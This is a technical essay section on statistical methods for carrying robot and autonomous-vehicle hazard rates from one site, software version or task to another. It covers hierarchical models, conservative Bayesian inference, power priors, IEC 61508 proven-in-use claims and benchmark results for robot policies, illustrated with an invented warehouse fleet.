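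Here $w_{si}$ is the share of site $s$'s hours in condition $i$, and $u_s$ is a multiplier with an average of 1 that accounts for everything unrecorded. If $k$ is 4, again chosen for illustration, the multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.5. Site C's six events are close to the 5.8 expected for such a busy site, so its multiplier is 1.02, and the model no longer lowers its rate towards those of quieter sites. For site F, the average rate is 0.90 per 1,000 hours, the same as from reweighting, and the 95th percentile is about 1.7. That range still leaves out the uncertainty in the two condition rates and any extra danger around lorry drivers.

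Very few researchers have published models of robot or driverless-vehicle failures by site. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) uses a hierarchical model of crash types and severity, but groups the vehicles by company and model year. Atreya and colleagues assign their robot comparisons to hidden categories of difficulty and let each policy's performance vary between categories. Their model ranks policies but doesn't estimate a failure rate for each institution.

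Jang's model comes closest. It covers 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles, with the crash rate for city $c$ and software version $v$ in period $t$ given by

$$\log \lambda_{c,v,t} = \beta_0 + x_{c,v,t}^\top\beta + \alpha_c + \gamma_v + \delta_{c,v}.$$

The attributes $x$ include road-type mix, junction density, weather and time of day. The other terms allow for remaining differences between cities ($\alpha_c$), between software versions ($\gamma_v$), and between versions in particular cities ($\delta_{c,v}$). The weight on each city's own record was between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented city's estimate depended more on the rest of the model than on its own crashes.

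Jang reports that partial pooling clearly beat separate estimates. But the test left out one city at a time, and a model without pooling can predict a missing city's rate only from its prior, so this result was expected. The mileage figures are also approximate, because Jang interpolated them from Waymo's published cumulative totals. An error in one city's mileage would look like a difference in its crash rate.

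Jang also wanted the estimate for Miami to draw most on data from similar cities. The method trains a neural network on data about roads, land use and population, and treats areas as similar if human drivers have similar crash rates there. That may be the wrong kind of similarity for a robot, since the cities where people crash most aren't always the ones where Waymo's software crashes most. Jang calculates that it would take about twelve cities to detect the advantage of the learned similarity.

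### Errors that every site shares

A hierarchical model treats the sites' failure rates as independent once the overall distribution is known. This assumption can fail when the robots all run the same policy. If a software update makes the policy misjudge distances to people in dark clothing, the hazard rate could double at all five warehouses on the same morning. The 95th percentile of the hazard rate at a new site running the updated policy would then be 2.37 per 1,000 hours instead of 1.19. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier variation between sites, because those sites all ran the same software.

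The invented fleet has five sites but only one policy version, so its records can't show how much versions differ, and opening another twenty warehouses with that version wouldn't help. Jang's $\gamma_v$ term allows for such differences. Under its prior, a version one standard deviation worse than average would typically have about 1.5 times the crash rate. An operator that has used several versions can estimate this spread from its own records. An operator that has used only one must assume a spread based on simulation tests or the developer's earlier releases, and should widen the predicted range for every site each time the policy changes.

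The same mistake is possible without an update. If a supplier switches to shiny wrapping that interferes with the cameras, every site that receives those goods will have more hazardous events in the same week. An analyst who treats the increases at five sites as independent evidence that warehouses are dangerous will overestimate the normal rate, and one who fits the model to the quiet months before the switch will underestimate the risk at site F. To distinguish a shared cause from a local one, the analyst needs the date and policy version of every event and the date of any change that reached several sites at once.

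## How much failure-free operation elsewhere should count

Pooling needs several sites and at least a few events, and a company about to open its second building may have neither. Suppose the company in the invented fleet had so far opened only site E, where its robots worked 2,000 hours without a hazardous event. It now plans a quieter warehouse, site G (also invented), where people will be near the robots for 10 percent of the hours instead of 20. The managers think G will probably be no more dangerous than E, but they aren't certain. They want to know how many of the 2,000 hours they can count towards G. (With all five sites open, they would have to use all five records. Picking E because it had no events would be cheating.)

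### Counting all of it or none of it

Counting all 2,000 hours treats an hour at E as if it were an hour at G, which is right only if G is certain to be no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of a little doubt in their 2020 study of self-driving cars. In their example, a developer is 90 percent confident before any road tests that its car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. It wants 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, or has no more than 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To reach that confidence, the car must drive 69 million miles in the first city without a fatality.

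If the developer is certain that a second city is no more dangerous than the first, the developer needs no further miles there. If it is 99 percent certain, it needs another 19 million. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city. The comparison with the first city is slightly unfair, because the developer started there with a strong belief about the car's fatality rate, while in the second city it has only the belief that the city is no more dangerous.

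Discarding the old record is wasteful too. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that repeating a test campaign after every change would be very expensive, and that the new campaign would usually be much smaller than the record it replaced. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) observes that small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. The old record is therefore still relevant, though it is hard to work out how relevant.

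### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for the failure probabilities at both sites. When nothing has failed, the result depends heavily on that prior, and its exact shape is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a few stated constraints on the prior, and here it gives the lowest confidence consistent with them.

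Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this to their example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. Let $X_A$ be the unknown probability that the car fails in a randomly drawn winter scenario, and $X_B$ the same for summer. The assessors commit themselves to three statements:

$$P(X_A \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le X_A) = \varphi .$$

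Before any driving, the first two give their confidence $\theta$ that each failure probability is below a demanding goal $\varepsilon$. The third gives their confidence $\varphi$ that summer is no worse than winter. They want to show that $X_B$ is below a target $p$, which is less strict than $\varepsilon$.

If scenarios are independent, the probability of $n_A$ winter and $n_B$ summer scenarios without a failure is

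$$L(x_A,x_B) = (1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}.$$

For any single joint prior $F$, Bayes' theorem then gives a confidence that $X_B \le p$. CBI takes the minimum over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of all priors that satisfy the three statements:

$$C = \inf_{F \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\int_{x_B \le p} L(x_A,x_B)\,dF}{\int L(x_A,x_B)\,dF}.$$

Infinitely many such priors exist. Salako, Strigini and Zhao found the worst one for these same statements. When $\varphi > \theta > 1-\theta$, it puts all its probability on four cases.

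| Case | $X_A$ | $X_B$ | Prior probability | If $\theta=0.8$, $\varphi=0.9$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe in both | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\theta+\varphi-1$ | 0.7 |
| Unsafe in both | just over $p$ | just over $p$ | $\varphi-\theta$ | 0.1 |
| Safe in winter, unsafe in summer | 0 | just over $p$ | $1-\varphi$ | 0.1 |
| Always fails in winter, safe in summer | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $1-\varphi$ | 0.1 |

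The first successful winter scenario eliminates the last case. From then on, the other three give

$$C = \frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (\varphi-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}} .$$

### What 1,000 winter scenarios are worth

The 2026 example sets the goal at 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios and the target at 1 in 1,000, with $\theta = 0.8$ and $\varphi = 0.9$. Suppose the car completes 200 summer scenarios without failing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 with no winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

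The prior in the table gives lower figures. With no winter record, all four cases are possible and the confidence is 0.827. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the formula above gives 0.847, and those scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. The prior satisfies all three statements, so the guaranteed minimum with that winter record can't be higher than 0.847. The published 0.899 therefore looks too high, unless the calculation used an assumption the paper omits. Both sets of figures support the same practical conclusion, that a winter scenario is worth between an eighth and a sixth of a summer one. The CBI figures below come from the prior in the table.

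### Why the benefit levels off

Each successful winter scenario makes it less likely that the car is unsafe in both seasons, because such a car would probably have failed by now. But it doesn't help rule out that the car is safe in winter and unsafe in summer, since that car would have the same winter record. Only summer driving can reduce the assessors' initial 10 percent doubt.

After a certain point, more failure-free winter driving lowers confidence. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios. After 10,000 it falls to 0.755, below the 0.827 for a car with no winter record. This happens because the worst-case prior treats a car that never fails in winter as unsafe in summer. A longer winter record makes it more likely that the car is of this kind, rather than one that rarely fails in winter.

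Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the belief that an extremely good winter car must be slightly too dangerous in summer. They suggest that an absurd worst case may mean the assessors know something relevant that they haven't stated. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues supply one such statement in their 2022 paper, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessors have confidence $\varphi$ that the new situation is no worse, whatever the true value of $X_A$. Under this stronger statement the old record no longer lowers confidence. As it grows without limit, confidence approaches

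$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}} .$$

With no summer scenarios this is $\varphi$, or 0.90, and with 200 it is 0.915. So until the car starts driving in summer, a winter record, however long, can't raise confidence above the assessors' confidence that summer is no worse.

The stronger statement can be reasonable for a new site. Salako and colleagues describe a stress test in which each type of demand is as dangerous as it will be in service, but the difficult types occur more often. The failure probability must then be lower in service than in the test, whatever its value in the test. The same argument would work for site G if its hazard rates with and without people nearby are the same as those at E, and if G has fewer hours with people nearby. The remaining doubt, $1-\varphi$, is the chance that either premise is false. Site F is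 busier than the other warehouses on average, so its managers can't use this argument.

### Power priors

Medical statisticians often want to use patients from an earlier trial without giving them full weight. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* does this with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(\lambda \mid D_A, a) \propto L(\lambda \mid D_A)^{a}\,\pi_0(\lambda).$$

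Here $D_A$ is the old data and $\pi_0$ is the prior before seeing it. A factor of 0 ignores the old data and a factor of 1 counts it in full. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the result as adding $a$ times the old number of patients to the new trial.

For a record with no events, the likelihood $e^{-\lambda T_A}$ becomes $e^{-a\lambda T_A}$, so site E's 2,000 hours count as $2{,}000a$ hours. If site G then runs for 1,000 hours without an event, and every rate was equally plausible to begin with, the 95 percent upper limit on G's rate is 3.0 divided by the total of $1{,}000 + 2{,}000a$ hours. The limit is 3.0 events per 1,000 hours if the managers ignore E, 1.5 if they count it at half weight, and 1.0 if they count it in full.

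The two methods behave very differently as the old record grows. The table again uses the example of the self-driving car with 200 summer scenarios. The power prior here starts with a probability of 0.8 at the goal and 0.2 at the target, so every column starts from the same confidence.

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Ignore them | Power prior, $a=0.16$ | Count them in full | CBI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
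| 0 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| 1,000 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.922 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.827 | 0.868 | 0.972 | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | 0.827 | 0.953 | over 0.999 | 0.755 |

A factor of 0.16 agrees with CBI at 1,000 winter scenarios but not at 10,000. With a fixed factor, the credit for winter operation grows without limit, so enough failure-free winter scenarios would make the assessors almost certain about summer, however small the factor. That is a serious weakness here, because another year at an old warehouse doesn't make the new one any more like it. An operator who prefers the simpler fixed factor could limit the total number of old hours that count, for example to 500.

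*A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes the factor as the expected agreement between old and new data. Statisticians can also give the factor its own prior and update it from the data. This works poorly when neither site has had an event, because two short event-free records agree even if one site is five times as dangerous as the other.

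### The factor and φ are judgements

Critics of power priors mainly object that nobody knows how to choose the factor, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*. The same objection applies to $\varphi$. One answer, from *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, is to repeat the analysis with several fixed values. The results for the car with 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios are below.

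| Confidence that summer is no worse ($\varphi$) | Confidence in the target |
|---:|---:|
| 0.85 | 0.807 |
| 0.90 | 0.847 |
| 0.95 | 0.885 |
| 0.99 | 0.915 |
| 1.00 | 0.922 |

With $\varphi = 0.85$, the result is lower than the 0.827 obtained by ignoring the winter. The old record helps only if $\varphi$ is above about 0.875, and it would be hard to justify choosing 0.90 over 0.85 to a regulator.

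Salako and colleagues suggest basing $\varphi$ on how often similar changes have made things worse in the past. Suppose an operator has moved its robots to new sites eight times and none of the moves raised the hazard rate. If the operator initially considered every frequency of harmful moves equally likely, the probability that the next move won't raise the hazard rate is 0.9. Reaching 0.99 would take 98 such moves. Few robot operators have that much history, and when events are rare it can take years to find out whether a single move raised the hazard rate.

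The objection is fair, but it also applies to the alternatives. Counting the old hours in full assumes that $\varphi$ is 1, and ignoring them sets $a$ to 0. An operator who writes down 0.9 at least gives an inspector a number to dispute. The operator should choose that number before running the calculation. Salako and colleagues call picking whichever form of prior knowledge gives the most favourable result "unethical and dangerous".

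FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers borrowing data from earlier trials. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), its central message is that drug companies should justify their priors explicitly and evaluate in advance how the design will perform, often by simulation. Site G's managers could do the same. They could simulate a warehouse three times as dangerous as E and see how often their method would approve it.

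The other inputs deserve as much scrutiny as $\varphi$. Lowering $\theta$ from 0.8 to 0.6 cuts the confidence from 0.847 to 0.720, a much bigger change than the 0.02 that 1,000 winter scenarios added. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, one of the researchers behind this work makes the general point that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could have before it.

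The formula also assumes that scenarios are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make a failure-free record look much stronger than it is. Its model adds a probability $\lambda$ that one failure immediately follows another. If failures are rare and $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in long runs separated by long gaps, and 1,000 successes in a row are only about as informative as 100 independent ones. A robot that repeats the same route every night could easily produce a record like this.

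The most pessimistic prior also depends on the claim being assessed, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If site G's managers want to know the probability of getting through the next year without an event, they have to do a new minimisation, because reusing the prior that was worst for a limit on the failure rate could give too optimistic an answer.

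### When the policy changes and the site does not

Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for a move to a new city and for a new version of the software. For an update, $X_A$ is the old version's failure probability and $X_B$ the new version's, both at the same site. The evidence for $\varphi$ differs between the two cases, because a site manager can compare two operational profiles, whereas a developer has to argue that the new software is no more dangerous in conditions that haven't changed.

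That argument is strong for some updates. If engineers add an independent device that can only stop the robot, and stopping is always safe, the new system can fail only where the old one would have failed. This supports the unconditional version of the "no worse" statement. Fixing a known bug gives weaker support, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Retraining a learned policy gives weaker support still, because it can worsen performance in some conditions, as it did for Liao and colleagues' robot arm. A run of successful updates isn't enough, since Zhao and colleagues warn that a downward trend in failures doesn't guarantee that the latest update was an improvement.

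An update can even make the whole system more dangerous while making the policy itself safer. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used laser sensors to trigger emergency braking. They tested the network at several stages of training on the same set of trips, then replayed each trip with the monitor on to see which crashes it would have prevented. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and in some cases the car with its monitor became less safe although the network alone became safer.

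This can happen because the monitor prevents only some kinds of crash, and training the network may mostly remove those same kinds. Suppose the network alone crashes 10 times per 1,000 kilometres and the monitor prevents 90 percent of those crashes, so one remains. After an update the network alone crashes only 5 times, but the monitor prevents 70 percent, so 1.5 remain. The simulated car was primitive and its training incomplete, so the study shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The same problem may arise with warehouse attendants who have learned to anticipate the old policy's mistakes.

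Using the old version's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new version is also a mistake, even if the new one is certainly better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this gives optimistic predictions. Suppose an old program was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. Its replacement is perfect if the old program was, and otherwise fails 5 percent of the time. After ten successful tests, the old program's expected failure probability would be 0.05 percent, because a program that fails half the time would almost never pass all ten. The replacement's would be 1.9 percent, because a program that fails 5 percent of the time often passes all ten. A developer who reused the old prior would underestimate the new program's failure probability by a factor of nearly 40.

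The CBI formula can't be used for the full invented fleet, which has had 15 events, but a power prior can. Suppose the company updates the policy at all five sites, and the robots then have 4 events in their first 2,000 hours. The new data alone give a rate of 2.0 events per 1,000 hours. Counting the old record in full gives 0.49, counting it at half weight gives 0.56, and counting it at one tenth gives 0.96. If the true rate were still 0.41, four or more events in 2,000 hours would happen only about 1 percent of the time. The managers should investigate the update before combining the new data with the old, which would obscure the apparent increase.

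### What IEC 61508 requires

Accounts differ on how much change the functional safety standard IEC 61508 allows in a "proven in use" claim. Salako and colleagues read it as requiring an identical system under identical conditions of use, which they think could reasonably be called too strict. On that reading, none of site E's hours would count towards G. Omron, which makes industrial automation equipment, describes a more flexible rule in its online guide, where the claim must also rely on analysis and testing if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way. For site G, that would mean at least showing that having fewer people nearby doesn't lead to some other change, such as faster driving in the empty aisles.

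Changes to the product are a bigger obstacle for learned policies. Cristal Standards (2026), a commercial guide, lists "no significant design changes" during the observed period among the conditions. The 61508 Association asks for evidence of the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, and for proof that someone regularly reviews the reliability data. A company that retrains its policy every month would probably have to start a new record every month. Freezing the policy would preserve the record but would leave known faults in place.

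According to Omron, even a successful claim can't replace the standard's requirements on hardware architecture, on calculating the rate of dangerous random hardware failures, or on how the system behaves when it detects a fault. The 61508 Association says the end user keeps overall responsibility even after delegating the assessment to a supplier, so a warehouse operator can't rely on the robot maker's word that the policy worked elsewhere.

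Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider their method suitable for safety arguments under IEC 61508. It could support such an argument by showing how much the old record adds under stated assumptions. However, they designed it for cases where the context has changed, and a proven-in-use claim excludes those cases on the strict reading. An operator should therefore present the result as additional evidence and meet the standard's other requirements separately.

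## Whether a hazard rate holds for other instructions and tasks

The robots in the invented fleet accept 12 fixed commands, all about moving closed totes, and have used nine of them. A generalist policy would accept any instruction a person can say. If site F's managers installed one, a night-shift worker could ask it to bring the coffee urn, and nothing in the fleet's 37,000 hours would resemble that task.

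An instruction is an operating condition, like lighting or floor gloss, but users choose it and can change it every minute. Their choices also depend on what the robot has done, so people who have watched it fetch totes safely may next ask it for a box cutter. Nobody can test every instruction, since just 20 actions, 200 objects and 50 destinations make 200,000 commands.

A new task can also bring hazards that the old count did not include. If the managers count only dropped totes and contacts above 100 newtons, they would miss a robot spilling hot coffee on someone's arm without touching them, and they could miss a cut, because a blade can cut skin with far less than 100 newtons. Before comparing rates, they have to check that their definition of a hazardous event covers the harm the new task could cause.

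### Eight safety limits for household tasks

Most published results for different tasks are success rates, so it matters how well success predicts safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, without changing the tasks. It recorded forces, positions and joint torques during each attempt, and afterwards compared them with eight kinds of limits.

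| What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|
| Contact between the arm and furniture | 200 newtons |
| Contact between a held object and furniture | 200 newtons |
| The hardest contact of any kind | 200 newtons |
| Movement of objects that are not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of an object in the gripper | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 newton-metres |
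| Contact between parts of the arm | None allowed |

Each limit applies only to tasks where it makes sense. The tilt limit, for example, doesn't apply to sliding a bottle into a wine rack, because that task requires tilting the bottle. An attempt counts as safe if it stays within every applicable limit from start to finish.

Fan and colleagues also score how badly an attempt breaks a limit. If a measurement peaks at $s$, its limit is $\tau$ and a clearly severe value is $s^*$, the score is

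$$d = \min\left(1, \frac{\max(0,\, s-\tau)}{s^*-\tau}\right).$$

For contact force, $s^*$ is 400 newtons, so a 300-newton contact scores 0.5 and a 500-newton contact scores 1. An attempt's overall score is the worst $d$ among its limits.

Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, 15 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average, yet each of those 15 broke a limit in 18 to 28 percent of its attempts. The nine policies tested on the kitchen tasks broke limits more often, each in 47 to 59 percent of all its attempts and 38 to 56 percent of its successful ones. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in the kitchen, 81.9 percent, but ranked sixth of the nine for safety.

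About 58 percent of failed attempts broke a limit, compared with 22 percent of successful ones. But success was a poor guide to which policy was safer on a given set of tasks. The rank correlation within a set was 0.34, so the more successful of two policies was also the safer one roughly two times in three, compared with half the time by chance.

On four of the 58 tasks that Fan and colleagues compared, every policy broke a limit in more than half of its successes. When the task was to take an item out of a drawer and put it on the counter, every success by every policy broke a limit. For pressing the start button on a microwave, the lowest share for any policy was 57 percent. These tasks may need firm contact, in which case the limit is wrong for them, or every policy may have learned the same rough technique. A warehouse operator would have to find out which before accepting such a command.

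These percentages are not hazard rates, since the simulated rooms contain no people and the checks don't cover heat or actual spills. The 200-newton limit comes from guidance on contact between robots and people, but here it mostly applies to furniture. The results also depend heavily on the limits. Lowering the contact limit to 100 newtons raises the average share of unsafe kitchen attempts from 51 to 74 percent, while raising it to 500 newtons reduces the share to 23 percent. The order of the policies changes less than the percentages, so the results are better for comparing policies than for predicting injuries.

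The same kind of problem appeared in a small test on a real arm, which put groceries in a box and succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts. In four of those successes, the item slipped or fell from the gripper too early but still ended up in the box. The researchers judged the attempts from video and could check only two of the eight kinds of limit.

### Large differences between similar tasks

A single policy's safety varied greatly by type of task. The table shows the results for π0.5 on LIBERO, with 200 attempts at each set of tasks.

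| Tasks | Success | Broke any limit | Contact above 200 newtons | Moved another object over 5 mm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Putting sealed groceries in a basket | 100.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Moving a bowl from various places to a plate | 99.0% | 24.5% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| Varied goals, such as opening a drawer | 99.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| Longer tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing it | 88.5% | 30.5% | 22.5% | 6.0% |

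In the first three rows, success is nearly perfect, but the share of unsafe attempts ranges from 2 to 32.5 percent. The type of danger also changes with the task. The policy mostly nudged neighbouring objects when it moved bowls, and mostly pushed too hard when it opened drawers or turned knobs. An operator who measured only the grocery tasks would have learned very little about either problem.

Hazard rates can differ even between nearly identical instructions. All ten tasks in the second row ask the robot to put the same black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place changes. Fan and colleagues report OpenVLA's results separately for each task, with 20 attempts per task. OpenVLA stayed within every limit in all 20 attempts when the bowl started on the stove, but in only seven when it started next to a box of cookies. If all ten tasks were equally safe, differences this large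 across the ten would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of the 20 attempts next to the cookie box. Most of its errors were pushes that moved another object more than 5 mm. Such a push is harmless if the object is a cookie box but could be dangerous if it is a pan of hot oil. Whether the same movement counts as a hazardous event therefore depends on what stands next to the bowl.

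The two policies had trouble with the same instructions. In a separate test of π0.5 on these ten tasks, 24 of its 29 unsafe successes came from the tasks with the bowl next to the cookie box and the bowl on top of a small dish, which were also OpenVLA's two least safe tasks. An operator could therefore use one policy's record to guess which instructions will cause trouble for another. Fixing one such instruction may make another worse. After the researchers gave π0.5 extra training on safe examples of these two tasks, its unsafe successes fell from 15 to 8 in 20 attempts on one task and rose from 9 to 11 on the other, though the rise is small enough that it could be chance.

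### Tests on real robots at 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on real robots in places such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. The open part of the study used blind pairwise comparisons of policies, as RoboArena did, on tasks that local evaluators made up with whatever objects they had. Over 41 days, the evaluators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. No policy was trained specifically for these tasks. The policies succeeded in 30.7 percent of attempts at tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty on a ten-point scale, and in 0.4 percent of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

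In a second part of the study, the researchers trained five VLA models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 fixed tasks, then gave each model 25 attempts per task. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in a pen holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 22 of 25 attempts. The same model, with the same amount of training, can therefore succeed in every attempt at one task and fail every attempt at another. The researchers appear to have trained a separate copy of each model for each task, so these results don't show how one fixed policy responds to two instructions.

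Evaluators stopped testing two of the 100 combinations of model and task for safety reasons. They stopped LingBot-VLA v2 after one attempt at putting a cup in a drawer with a two-armed robot, and GR00T N1.7 after nine attempts at taking a bowl out of a microwave. On the same type of robot, LingBot-VLA v2 succeeded in 96 percent of its attempts at the microwave task, and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 72 percent of its attempts at sweeping up tissues with a dustpan. Someone who had seen only these better results would have had little reason to expect a safety stop.

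Safety stops cannot be identified from the scores alone. Evaluators could end any attempt that risked damage, and it then scored zero, the same as an attempt in which the robot made no progress. Attempts skipped after a safety stop also scored zero.

### Separating a policy's ability from a task's difficulty

Each task in the open part of the study had only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a success rate for that task. Nguyen and colleagues therefore share data between tasks with a model that psychologists developed for exams. If policy $p$ has ability $\theta_p$ and task $t$ has difficulty $\beta_t$, the probability of success is

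$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_t)}}.$$

The model raises its estimate of a task's difficulty when both policies fail at it, and mostly adjusts its estimates of the two policies' abilities when only one fails. It takes its starting estimate of the difficulty from the evaluator's rating from 1 to 10 and adjusts it using the results. This works like the hierarchical model for warehouses, with tasks in place of sites.

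The model can also predict failure rates for tasks that a policy has never tried. Suppose the invented fleet's policy fails 1 percent of its attempts at an easy command and 10 percent at a hard one, and a new version fails only 0.5 percent at the easy command. In the model, this improvement corresponds to a higher ability, which gives a predicted failure rate of 5.2 percent for the new version at the hard command. When failures are rare, a given increase in ability cuts the failure rate of every task by about the same factor.

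That prediction assumes that a policy that is better at one task is better at all of them. The drawer and marker tasks contradict this. LingBot-VLA v2 was far better than MolmoAct2 at one and far worse at the other, so a single ability estimate for each policy can't fit both results. Rankings also changed between the two parts of the study. On one type of arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLA models in the open tasks but first after training on the fixed ones. An operator could estimate a policy's ability separately for each group of tasks, such as lifting or opening, but would then need data for every group.

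Difficulty is also different from danger. Carrying a full kettle across a room is easy, but one mistake could scald someone. A warehouse that wanted to use this model for hazardous events should have its safety engineers rate how easily each task could cause harm and how severe that harm could be, instead of how hard the task is to finish.

### Guarantees for the next task

A different method gives a guarantee about new tasks without modelling what makes them difficult. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, start by choosing a required level of performance $B$, such as a success rate of 99 percent. Let $J$ be the policy's true average performance on a task drawn at random from all the tasks it might receive. From test data, they calculate an $\varepsilon$ such that, with confidence $1-\delta$,

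$$P(J \ge B) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

In other words, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new tasks will fall short.

The calculation is simplest if the testers know the policy's performance on each sampled task exactly. Suppose they draw $n$ tasks at random and all of them meet the requirement. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks fell short, the chance of missing every such task would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

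$$\varepsilon = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

For 95 percent confidence, $\varepsilon$ is roughly $3/n$, so this is the rule of three with tasks in place of hours. It takes 59 tasks to get $\varepsilon$ below 5 percent. If the nine commands the invented fleet has used were a random sample of everything staff will ask for, and all nine were acceptably safe, up to 28 percent of future requests might still not be acceptably safe.

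In practice, testers have to estimate performance on each task from a limited number of attempts. So Schnitzer and colleagues calculate a lower confidence limit for each task, count how many of these limits fall below $B$, and allow for a few of the limits being wrong. With 200 tasks that all pass, 99 percent confidence overall and the settings from their experiments, this raises $\varepsilon$ from 2.3 percent to about 7 percent. They tested the method on simulated robots that walked, ran or moved between zones. Its guarantees held in every case and were close to the true figures, which they estimated from ten million attempts in each simulation.

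The amount of testing needed is a problem for rare hazards. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one command causes no more than 1 event per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of testing without an event. Testing 59 commands this way would take 177,000 hours, nearly five times the invented fleet's total. The theorem would require even more hours, because each task's limit has to hold with much higher confidence than 95 percent.

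The guarantee also concerns a task's average performance over many attempts. That suits a warehouse command that robots repeat all day, but someone who asks a home robot to deep-fry chips once cares about that single attempt. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that a guarantee for a single attempt at a new task can use only one attempt from each sampled task, so a thousand attempts at the same task would count as one.

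A harder condition to meet is that the sampled tasks and the next one must all be independent draws from the same distribution. Users' requests may not be. Developers usually test tasks they think are reasonable, while users may ask for things no developer would think of. Requests also come in clusters. For example, a leaking pipe can lead ten people to ask for the same unfamiliar job in one afternoon. And as users learn what the robot can do, they ask for more. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such changes in the distribution to future work.

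An operator could come closer to meeting the condition by drawing test commands at random from a log of real requests. The guarantee would then apply to that log's mix of requests. If the mix later shifts by a total variation distance of 0.10, the share of unacceptable requests can rise by up to ten percentage points. Even if the share stays at 5 percent, it could include the requests most likely to injure someone, because the guarantee doesn't limit how bad those tasks are.

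### Predicting safety from the words of an instruction

Similar instructions often lead to similar results, so the wording of an untested instruction might help predict how well a policy will do on it. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, tried this with existing results for up to 81 tasks. They converted each instruction into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for instructions with similar meanings. They then used a small neural network to predict each policy's performance from the embedding.

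Ordinary embeddings gave too much weight to nouns. "Open the drawer" came out closer to "close the drawer" than to "open the cupboard", to take an illustrative case. The researchers therefore combined an embedding of the verb with one of the whole instruction:

$$e = 0.8\,e_{\text{verb}} + 0.2\,e_{\text{instruction}} + 0.1\,z,$$

where $z$ is random noise that separates instructions whose embeddings would otherwise be almost the same. These embeddings generally predicted results better than ordinary ones, which in turn did better than random numbers. They were still worse than embeddings fitted to the complete results, so the wording leaves out some of what determines performance. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be in the robot's first view of the scene.

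Giving the verb extra weight is probably a mistake when predicting hazards. "Pick up the mug" and "pick up the knife" share a verb, so this method would treat them as close neighbours. The two tasks may well have similar success rates, but the danger depends on the object. An embedding for predicting hazards would need to represent temperature, sharpness, weight and contents, and the researchers would need a record of hazardous events to train it on.

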